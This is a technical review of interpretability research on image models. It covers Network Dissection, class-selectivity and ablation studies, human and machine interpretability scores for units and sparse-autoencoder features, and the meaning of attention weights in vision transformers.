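*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) also uses intersection over union (IoU) as its score, applied to regions of images. It records a unit's activation at every position in a large collection of labelled images and sets a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of these values exceed. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled mask and marks every pixel above the threshold. The unit's score for a concept such as "bus" is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled "bus", divided by the number that are either. A unit that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector of that concept.

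This is a low bar. If the marked and labelled regions are equally large, an overlap of 8 per cent is enough to pass. The fixed threshold also makes every unit count as active at the same share of positions, so the score doesn't reflect how sparse the unit was to begin with. And a concept that covers a fifth of all pixels can't pass however good the match, because the unit's marked region is much smaller and limits the score to about 0.025.

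Still, people often agreed with the automatic labels. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 strongly activating image patches per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that had a good human-written description, raters accepted the automatic label for 71 per cent and the human-written one for 91 per cent. In the first layer, where units respond to simple patterns that the list of concepts covers poorly, raters accepted the automatic label for only 37 per cent.

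Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of them, produced by rotating the activation space. The next layer can undo a rotation, so no information is lost, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Units therefore match nameable concepts far more often than random directions do, but they may not be the best directions. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues grouped a layer's activity into clusters, took one direction from each cluster, and found that the top images for these directions resembled one another more than the top images for single units did.

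### The butterfly unit in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues compared the rival measures on the same units. They passed about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. To measure precision, they followed Zhou and Khosla's earlier method. They took the 60 images that activated each unit most and counted the unit as a detector if more than 75 per cent of them came from one class.

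One unit passed easily. Of its top 60 images, 59 showed monarch butterflies, and its class selectivity index was 0.92. But the photographs included 1,241 monarchs, so the threshold that gives this precision misses 95 per cent of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold with the highest informedness, 0.82, over 99 per cent of the images that activated the unit were not monarchs. (Gale and colleagues call this the false-alarm rate, but it is 1 minus precision.)

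No unit in the network met the localist criterion. The closest was another monarch unit, which 8 per cent of monarch images activated more strongly than any image from another class. The class selectivity index made units look far more selective, with 1,487 of the 2,239 units in the last hidden layer scoring above 0.9. Many of these scores meant little, since units tended to score almost as high for their second-best class (0.83 on average) as for their best (0.85). One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans.

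Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but their figures support a narrower claim. Only one photograph in 581 showed a monarch, so a unit that responded to every monarch would still have to reject more than 99.8 per cent of the other images for half of its alarms to be correct. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a unit in a scene classifier that separated aircraft from other ImageNet classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, which others count as a success. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of other images that the unit correctly rejects. The butterfly unit's informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent, so by this measure it does better than the aircraft unit, although Gale and colleagues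 do not count it as a detector. Leaving out the photographs that AlexNet got wrong may make the butterfly unit look somewhat better than it is. Gale and colleagues say that what to call a detector is ultimately a matter of terminology. One standard they consider is a threshold with more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which is hard to meet for a rare class.

Their check of Network Dissection is harder to dismiss. They took units that it had labelled as bus detectors and showed them 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of which were of buses. For every unit, fewer than 60 of the 100 images that activated it most were of buses. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest overlap score had no buses in its top 100. Some of the errors may come from the labels, because ImageNet gives each photograph one class and a street scene filed under another class can contain a bus.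 But a unit whose strongest responses are nearly all to other things is a poor bus detector by ordinary standards.

VGG-16, trained on scenes, had seven so-called bus detectors, and the sparsest of them had the lowest precision, 8 per cent. It responded to only 22 per cent of images without buses and had the second-highest class selectivity index. The unit with the highest precision, 53 per cent, responded to 49 per cent of images without buses. All seven responded at least weakly to over 90 per cent of buses. Seven units can't establish a trend, but they show that a unit can respond to fewer images than another and still have less reliable strongest responses.

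Gale and colleagues also generated images that activate each unit as strongly as possible and asked people whether each unit's images had an object in common. At least 80 per cent of viewers said yes for 4 per cent of units in the last convolutional layer and 3 per cent in the layer after it. The figure was 59 per cent for output units, each of which is trained to respond to one class.

### Removing selective units

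A unit may track a class without the network relying on that unit. The usual test is ablation, which means holding the unit at zero and measuring how much worse the network does on test images. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to networks trained on handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on ImageNet. For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

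Morcos and colleagues inferred that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods based on studying such units could be misleading. They limited the claim to selectivity for classes because they had not measured selectivity for features.

The main reply was that averaging accuracy over all classes had hidden large losses on a few. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports removing a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

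Picking out the worst-hit class after the fact will sometimes turn up a large drop by luck, so the comparison with random directions matters. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random combinations of units and found smaller worst-case drops. They found that selective units tended to cause larger worst-case drops, but the strength of this link is less clear. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a 2018 review, reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude, with some selective units critical to a class and many unimportant.

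In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended the test to groups of units. Of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy, which fell to 64.0 per cent when these four units were removed. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Removing the top 20 cut accuracy on ski resorts to 53.5 per cent but barely changed accuracy over all classes. When they removed the other 492 units instead, the network still scored 77.7 per cent on ski resorts.

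A unit that responds to snow can help identify more than one kind of scene. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a concept were important to many classes, while units important to only one class, or to none, matched less well. A unit with a clear meaning can therefore have a low class selectivity index, and a search for the most class-selective units may miss the most interpretable ones.

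Redundancy is another reason to distrust single ablations. Suppose two units both respond to snow and the next layer uses whichever response is larger. Removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both would leave the network unable to detect snow. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) partly supports this. It confirms that selectivity is a poor indicator of classification performance when units are ablated across layers, but finds that the two are positively correlated when units are ablated cumulatively within one layer.

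### Training networks to be less selective

Even a perfect ablation study removes units from a network that learned to depend on them. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, put selectivity into the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity index.

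A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Because the index is differentiable, ordinary training can adjust the weights to raise or lower it.

In an 18-layer convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on class selectivity lowered the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12 and left accuracy at the level reached without a penalty. Accuracy got steadily worse only when the index fell below about 0.10. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, and the strongest reward reported for Tiny ImageNet left accuracy near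 25 per cent.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective under the penalty, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity they could recover hardly changed. This is a large exception, because researchers mostly look for object detectors in the layers near the output.

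The experiment also shows the opposite case to the scattered unit: a unit can respond much more to one class than to the rest and still be active on most images. In networks rewarded for selectivity so strongly that they lost accuracy, most units were still active on at least 80 per cent of images.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from these results that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead anyone trying to understand a network. The results support a narrower claim, that convolutional image classifiers can work with little class selectivity. They leave open whether the selective units in an ordinary network, the kind people want to explain, are idle or unreadable. Selective units may also matter more early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity in early and intermediate layers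 rises sharply in the first few passes through the training data and then falls, and that ablating selective units does much more damage during that early phase than later.

### Units in transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, where a channel is an obvious unit. A vision transformer has several possible units. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to oriented patterns, uses three: the coordinates of the token vectors, the neurons in the small network that each layer applies to every token, and the latents of an SAE. It relies mainly on the latents, which it treats as the closest available approximation to monosemantic units. A score for "units" in a transformer therefore depends on which kind of unit is measured, a choice that hardly arose for AlexNet.

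Some recent work avoids the confusion between the older measures by scoring each property separately. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) first selects the 50 neurons in a transformer's last block with the largest estimated effect on a class's output if each were fixed at its mean. It then measures how well each neuron separates the class from other images and, separately, how its peak responses are distributed among classes. The lighthouse unit would do well on both measures, while a snow unit might separate ski resorts well but still respond to many other classes.

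Like precision among the top 60, other methods still leave out images that contain the feature but don't activate the neuron. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to assess whether a neuron's most strongly activating images share one visual feature, although it adds a prediction test on held-out images as a check.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) most directly challenges the practice of reading a unit's role from its responses. It trains one SAE on the activations of a vision transformer and another on estimates of how much each component contributes to the output. For a given class, it finds the latent that correlates best with the class, ablates the corresponding components, and compares the damage with the damage to a different, randomly chosen class.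 In later layers, the activations carried more information about the class, but the most active token features had become inhibitory, meaning they worked against the classification. A researcher who took strong activity as a sign of support would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. The test used only ten images per class, so it is better evidence that this reversal can happen than of how common it is.

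*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) applies ablation to models that combine images and text. It ranks neurons by their estimated causal effect on four tasks, including answering questions about images and reading text in them, and takes the top 1 per cent for each task. Removing the most damaging groups hurt performance much more than removing random groups of the same size. But because the neurons were chosen for their effects, this doesn't show whether sparse or selective responses would have identified them.

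A clear example of a detector in a transformer comes from outside vision. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in number puzzles and finds neurons that respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. On boards with two such cells, ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 on average and barely affected the other cell. These neurons therefore both respond selectively to a cell's state and affect the model's prediction for that cell. The puzzle's rules define exactly what there is to detect, but photographs have no such rules, and a unit for "snow" may also respond to clouds, sand or white paint.

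## Do people understand sparse and localised responses better?

No rule defines what counts as snow in a photograph, but researchers can still test whether people can predict what a unit responds to. Two large studies did this and also measured how sparse or localised the responses were. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that sparser units were no easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that people did better with models whose features respond to small regions of an image. Both results can be true because the first compares units within a model and the second compares the averages of six models.

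### Picking the image that activates a unit

Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. These included two vision transformers, two models trained on 400 million captioned images, and a version of the convolutional network ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. In each model they drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, so the wide late layers would not dominate the sample. They chose 84 units per model for the main comparison and collected answers on 767 units in all.

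In each trial of this forced-choice task, a participant saw nine images that activate a unit most strongly, nine that activate it least, and two new images, one from each extreme. The participant chose which new image belonged with the strongly activating set, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned whether the choice was right. Thirty people judged each unit. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

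The study collected 133,310 responses from online workers and based its results on the 76,000 that passed its quality checks. With natural photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model. No newer model clearly beat GoogLeNet, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible helped less than photographs.

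The 80 per cent score was for new images from the very ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images for ResNet-50 and its captioned-image counterpart. Scores dropped sharply even when the stronger image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and people shown synthetic examples then scored close to chance. Units that were easy in the first version of the test were often hard in the second. People had learned what the unit's extreme responses look like, but this told them little about its ordinary behaviour.

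The harder version would be a poor test of very sparse units. A unit that fires on only one image in a thousand is inactive at the 99th percentile, so it would be inactive on both new images and the question would have no right answer. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 15 units of GoogLeNet and found that their activations tapered off smoothly, so this problem probably affected few of the units they tested.

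### Sparseness and contrast in single units

Units in the same model differed much more in how easy they were to understand than models did, so Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties that might explain why. They hypothesised that a unit that rarely fires may be sensitive to one particular thing, which people could then spot. They also hypothesised that a unit whose response is concentrated in one place may be easier to understand, because people can see what it is responding to.

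To test the first idea, they measured sparseness on ImageNet's validation images in two ways, as the share of positions in a unit's map where the value is zero or negative, and as the share of images for which the whole map is zero or negative (lifetime sparsity). Both measures were at most weakly related to the human scores. To test the second idea, they used the local contrast of the maps in convolutional networks. Its rank correlation with the scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, depending on the model.

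With only 84 units, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.21 in magnitude to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 per cent level, so the study could have missed a weak relation. The scores are also noisy. If people's true rate of correct answers for a unit is 80 per cent, a score based on thirty answers will typically differ from it by about seven percentage points. But noise cannot explain the lack of a strong relation, because another predictor, described below, has a correlation of 0.80 with the same scores.

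The measures are a better reason for caution. Suppose one unit is silent on nine images in ten and responds everywhere in the tenth, while another responds to every image but only in a tenth of each map. Both are zero at 90 per cent of positions, but the first unit has lifetime sparsity without locality and the second has locality without lifetime sparsity, so the first measure can't test either property separately. Treating values at or below zero as silence also makes less sense in networks with GELU than in those with ReLU.

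The task is also a weak test of sparsity, because it shows people only the extremes of a unit's range. Those extremes may be as easy to recognise in a unit that also responds weakly to half of all images as in one that responds to nothing else. The null result therefore shows only that, within a model, knowing how often a unit is silent doesn't help us predict whether people will recognise its strongest images.

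### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Testing 767 units with human participants cost about $12,000, too much to extend the method to whole networks. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a calculation called the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a program tuned to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

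Let E⁺ be the nine strongly activating examples, E⁻ the nine weakly activating ones, q⁺ the correct new image and q⁻ the other. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between an image and a set of examples. The program computes

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and turns D into a probability of choosing correctly, σ(αD), where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when D is zero. The unit's score is the average over 20 such pairs. The constant α is the only part fitted to human answers, and 5 per cent of the annotated units were enough to fit it.

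The score correlates at 0.80 with the human results for single units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a workshop version of the same work, estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because the human scores are noisy. To test the score on new units, the researchers picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then tested them on 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units.

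Because the scoring needed no human participants, the team could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. The easiest units were about equally easy in every model. Most of the difference between models came from the lowest-scoring units, which in some models clustered near chance. A model's average can therefore fall because a minority of its units are uninterpretable, even if the rest are just as clear as in other models.

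A high score means that the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike and differ from those that activate it least. This is weak evidence that the unit has learned anything, since even the units of an untrained ResNet-50 score well above chance. But the method would allow a much better test of sparsity than 84 units per model, because computing both the score and lifetime sparsity for every unit takes little compute.

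### Answering correctly without understanding the unit

In their 2024 workshop paper, Zimmermann and colleagues describe two ways participants can solve the forced choice. They can identify what the strongly activating examples have in common and choose the new image that shares it. Or they can identify what the weakly activating examples have in common and rule out the new image that shares it. For example, if the weak examples all show corn and one of the new images does too, the other image must be the answer, whatever the unit responds to.

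The automatic score allows the same shortcut. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.3 to both the strong and the weak examples, while q⁻ has a similarity of 0.3 to the strong examples and 0.6 to the weak ones. Then D = 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3, and the program favours the right answer although neither q⁺ nor q⁻ closely matches the strong examples.

Colin and colleagues measured how much the shortcut helps people. They repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activate the unit. Such images give almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50 per cent, the chance level. They scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (1,840 trials). Both scores are significantly above chance,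 and they differ from each other.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Subtracting each model's baseline leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. Colin and colleagues take this as evidence that raw scores from the forced-choice task can't rank models. But the reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. A common alternative is to divide the gain by the room left above the baseline, since a model that starts at 60 per cent can gain at most 40 points. That gives 23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for ViT-B/32, or about 57 per cent for both. Under either correction, the original three-point lead is no evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

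The shortcut also weakens the null result on sparseness, though Colin and colleagues direct their criticism at comparisons between models. If some units are easy only because the images that activate them least share an obvious theme, units will differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to when they fire. This would make a real link between sparseness and understanding harder to detect.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

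Colin and colleagues removed the shortcut by designing two tasks that offer no wrong answer to eliminate. They studied six vision transformers. Two of these, the small ViT-S and the medium-sized ViT-B, were trained to name the contents of labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained on broad data for general use: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP, and SigLIP, a Google model that, like CLIP, learned from images with text. All four are the same size as ViT-B.

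The features were latents of sparse autoencoders, not single neurons. The same group had compared the two in 2024. For each model, a TopK autoencoder with k = 38 took the patch tokens of the last layer as input. Colin and colleagues took one ImageNet image from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each image. This gave 1,677 trials per model but only 545 to 1,305 different features, because the same feature could be among the top three for several images.

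Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates a feature, nine photographs that also do, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature responds. The heatmaps came from RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's response changes. In one task, participants clicked where the feature should appear in a new photograph. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After quality checks, the study had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

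Scoring a click takes some care, because a heatmap can have one small hot spot or a broad warm area. Colin and colleagues first find the percentile p of the clicked point, the share of pixels that are no hotter. They also find the percentile m of the heatmap's mean value. The score is

0.5 · p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on the coldest point of the heatmap scores 0, one at the mean value scores 0.5, and one on the hottest point scores 1. Suppose someone clicks at the 90th percentile. If the heatmap is broad and its mean lies at the 50th percentile, the click scores 0.90. If most of the heatmap is cold and the mean lies at the 80th percentile, the same click scores 0.75.

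Random clicks spread evenly over the image score 0.75 − m/2 on average, which is 0.50 for the broad heatmap and 0.35 for the concentrated one. The 0.5 that Colin and colleagues call the chance level is therefore only approximate. Since random clicking scores lower on localised features, the formula does not favour them by itself.

However, people do not click at random. Photographs tend to have a main object, and the selected features are the ones that matter most for naming it. Someone who always clicked on the object might do quite well without understanding the feature. Showing people uninformative examples, as in the forced-choice control, would measure this effect.

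The descriptions have two scores. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs. Mismatched descriptions and images average 0.19 on this score. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured by a language model that compares sentences.

### What the six models scored

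The table gives Colin and colleagues' results for each model. Click scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. The second row gives scores for the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score (RISE) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Click score (HSIC) | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
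| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beats all four foundation models of its size on clicks, plausibility and agreement. It also stayed ahead of them on plausibility each time Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with one of six other programs that compare images and text. This makes it less likely that ViT-B's lead comes from using CLIP, one of the models compared, to compute the original score. SigLIP came last among the models of this size even when SigLIP was used to compute the score.

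None of the interpretability scores correlated significantly with a model's accuracy on ImageNet, how well it divided an image into labelled regions, or how well it identified which patches belong to the same object.

People understood features better in models with more localised responses. For every feature, Colin and colleagues computed the Hoyer measure (1 for a heatmap with a single nonzero pixel, 0 for a uniform one) on the heatmaps of the nine images that activated it most strongly, then averaged the results over each model's features. Across the six models, this average had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest that a small highlighted region gives people something definite to look at, while a diffuse response leaves them to guess what the highlighted regions share.

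Although the paper labels these figures as Spearman rank correlations, they must be ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which also depend on the size of the differences. With six models and no ties, the three highest possible rank correlations are 1, 0.94 and 0.89, which rules out 0.91 and 0.99. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short report on the click task by Colin, Oliver and Serre, gives several of the same values as r, the usual symbol for Pearson's correlation.

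With only six models, a sample correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.99. The study also compared eleven properties of the models with three interpretability scores each, and among 33 correlations one or two will usually pass the 5 per cent test by chance. The correlation of 0.99 for plausibility would remain significant after correcting for this, but the 0.82 for agreement (p = 0.048) would not.

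The Hoyer measure also captures only part of locality. Shuffling a heatmap's pixels can scatter a single hot spot across the image, but the Hoyer score stays the same. To check whether the hot pixels lie together, Colin and colleagues measured how well each heatmap compresses, since a picture with large connected areas makes a smaller file. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to do better on all three scores, but only the link with agreement was significant.

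Locality goes along with another property, agreement with people about broad categories. The short report compares each model with people on an odd-one-out task, in which they see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. When the pictures show very different things, so that the choice depends on broad categories, CLIP and ViT-B agree with people about 51 per cent of the time and SigLIP 41 per cent; guessing would give 33 per cent. This agreement has a correlation of 0.84 with the click score (the rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.77). Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models are too few to separate the two properties. People may understand ViT-B's features because they are compact or because they follow categories that people already use.

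Comparing DINOv3 with DINOv2 does not clearly separate them. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scores 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on clicks, which Colin and colleagues treat as an encouraging sign that training for locality works. But the two models have almost the same plausibility, 0.259 and 0.260. If locality tracks plausibility as closely as a correlation of 0.99 implies, the models must also be fairly close in measured locality, and most of the gap in click scores must have another cause. Training one model twice, with and without encouraging local features, would be a cleaner test.

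### The same heatmaps in three roles

The click study shows participants RISE heatmaps as part of the explanation, scores their clicks against the same heatmaps, and applies the Hoyer measure to them to compute each model's locality score. If RISE works badly on one model and produces blurred heatmaps for compact features, participants get a vague explanation, their clicks are scored against an unreliable answer, and the model's locality score drops. Measured locality and understanding would then fall together even though the features had not changed.

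Colin and colleagues tested one of these roles by scoring the original clicks against HSIC, which covers up parts of the image like RISE but uses a different statistic to decide which parts matter. The hottest points of the HSIC maps nearly always fell in hot regions of the RISE maps. With HSIC as the correct answer, ViT-B still came first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP still took the last two places. The clicks therefore did not just reflect a quirk of RISE.

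The order of the other models is less certain. ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP, and ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71, which is not significant with only six models (p = 0.11).

The rescoring also doesn't change the other two uses of RISE. Participants had already studied RISE heatmaps before they clicked, so a bad heatmap could still have misled them. Colin and colleagues did not recompute the locality correlation with HSIC maps, so both quantities behind the 0.91 still depend on RISE. An SAE latent has its own map, with one value per patch token, which could provide a separate measure of locality. This measure would be imperfect because attention mixes information between patches, so a latent may fire at one patch in response to content in another.

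The description scores are better evidence for locality than the clicks because they depend less on the heatmaps. The agreement score compares descriptions only with each other. The plausibility score uses crops around the heatmap's hottest point, which might favour compact features, but scoring whole photographs gave similar results. But participants in the description task saw the heatmaps, so a blurred heatmap could still have lowered both scores.

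### Equal L0 and unequal understanding

Each of the six autoencoders keeps exactly 38 latents active per patch token, but the models' click scores range from 71 to 86, so the number of active latents can't explain the difference. If anything, a higher proportion of active latents goes with a higher score. ViT-S has a dictionary of 3,840 latents and the others have 7,680, so about 1 per cent of its latents are active on a patch, compared with 0.5 per cent for DINOv2. ViT-S scores nine points higher than DINOv2.

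This is good evidence that a sparse code does not guarantee readable features, but it can't show whether changing the sparsity of one model's code would make its features easier to read. Testing that would require comparing several autoencoders for the same model with different values of k.

The autoencoders also differed in how well they reconstructed the models' activations, even with equal k. They accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the two supervised models, 80 per cent in DINOv2 and 90 per cent in SigLIP. Across the six models, better reconstruction went with lower click scores. The correlation calculated from the published figures is −0.76, which is not significant with so few models. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction can't explain the differences in click scores, because ViT-S and ViT-B are reconstructed almost equally well but their scores differ by almost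 six points. Still, the most readable features came from autoencoders that left more of the network's activity unexplained, and people might have found the unexplained part harder to understand.

The study also excluded some of the features that would have tested sparsity most directly, those active on more than 10 per cent of patch tokens. That threshold is about twenty times the average for most of the dictionaries. The exclusion removed only 7 to 90 candidates per model, so it probably had little effect on the averages, but the results don't show whether people can understand very dense features.

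The dictionaries vary from one training run to the next. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, 50 to 84 per cent of the original features had a close match in the new dictionary. Restricting the comparison to those features changed each model's click score by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

### Averages of models and differences between units

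A property can predict how models rank in interpretability without predicting which features within a model people will understand. Suppose one model has three features with locality scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and click scores of 70, 72 and 70, while another has three with locality scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and click scores of 85, 87 and 85. The second model has higher averages on both measures, so locality and click score are clearly linked across the models. But within each model their correlation is zero, so choosing the most local features would not help find the ones people understand best. Something else about the second model, such as its training data, could have raised both averages.

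Averaging also makes correlations look stronger, because it cancels errors in the scores of single units. When Zimmermann and colleagues computed their automatic scores with LPIPS, an older measure of image similarity, instead of DreamSim, the correlation with human scores was only about 0.5 for single units but above 0.9 for averages over whole experimental conditions. Some of those conditions were harder versions of the task, which widened the range of scores and helped to raise the correlation. A locality correlation of 0.91 across six models could therefore occur even if the correlation across individual features is moderate or absent.

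The local contrast test from 2023 comes closest to the missing comparison, and it found almost nothing. But it differs from the click study in several other ways. It used single units from many layers of convolutional networks instead of latents from the last layer of transformers. It measured contrast across the validation images, while the Hoyer score covers only the nine images that activate a feature most. People also don't have to locate the feature in the forced-choice task, so a compact response is less likely to help them.

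Colin and colleagues' own data could show whether locality predicts how well people understand individual features within each model. The scores for individual features would be noisy, because most features received only one to three clicks. The team chose this design because a pilot study had shown that testing many features a few times each gives a more stable average for a model than testing a few features many times.

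Current evidence gives some reason to prefer models with compact features when people will have to interpret the features, but it doesn't justify trusting a particular unit just because it seldom fires or its response covers a small area.

### Feeling sure of an explanation

People's confidence in their understanding is not a reliable substitute for these tests. In the description task, participants were most confident about DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but it came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues report correlations of only 0.34 between confidence and plausibility and 0.30 between confidence and agreement. Across the averages in the table, the correlation between confidence and click score is about 0.04.

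Confidence predicted accuracy better in the forced-choice study. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, for almost all models, people shown natural photographs as examples were right more often when they felt sure. With synthetic examples, this held for two models at most. Feedback may explain part of the difference between the studies. Participants in the forced-choice study learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they could adjust their confidence. People who describe a feature in words, including researchers who name a latent after looking through its top images, have no correct description to compare theirs with.

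## What does concentrated attention show?

The heatmaps in the click study came from hiding parts of an image and recording what changed. Vision transformers provide a map that takes less computation, because attention already gives every patch a weight. When most of the weight falls on one part of an image, that alone is weak evidence that the part decided the output, because many large models also concentrate attention on patches of plain background.

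### From scores to weights

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of each token j and divides by the square root of the key's length, which gives a score sᵢⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

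which are positive and sum to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In an image of 196 patches, the CLS token's weights on the patches form a 14×14 grid, which researchers often display as the model's attention map.

An attention weight scales a token's value vector in this sum, but the token's contribution also depends on the vector's length. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector close to zero adds less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a long value vector.

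Softmax gives every patch a weight above zero because the exponential of any score is positive, although a computer may round a tiny weight down to zero. L0 therefore counts all 196 patches every time, which makes it useless for ordinary attention. Sparsemax, an alternative that can give exact zeros, sets αⱼ = max(sⱼ − τ, 0) and chooses τ so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2, softmax gives 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15, while sparsemax, with τ = 0.75, gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A related family of functions, entmax, covers the range between the two. A zero weight guarantees that the head takes nothing directly from that patch, but earlier layers may already have mixed the patch's content into other tokens.

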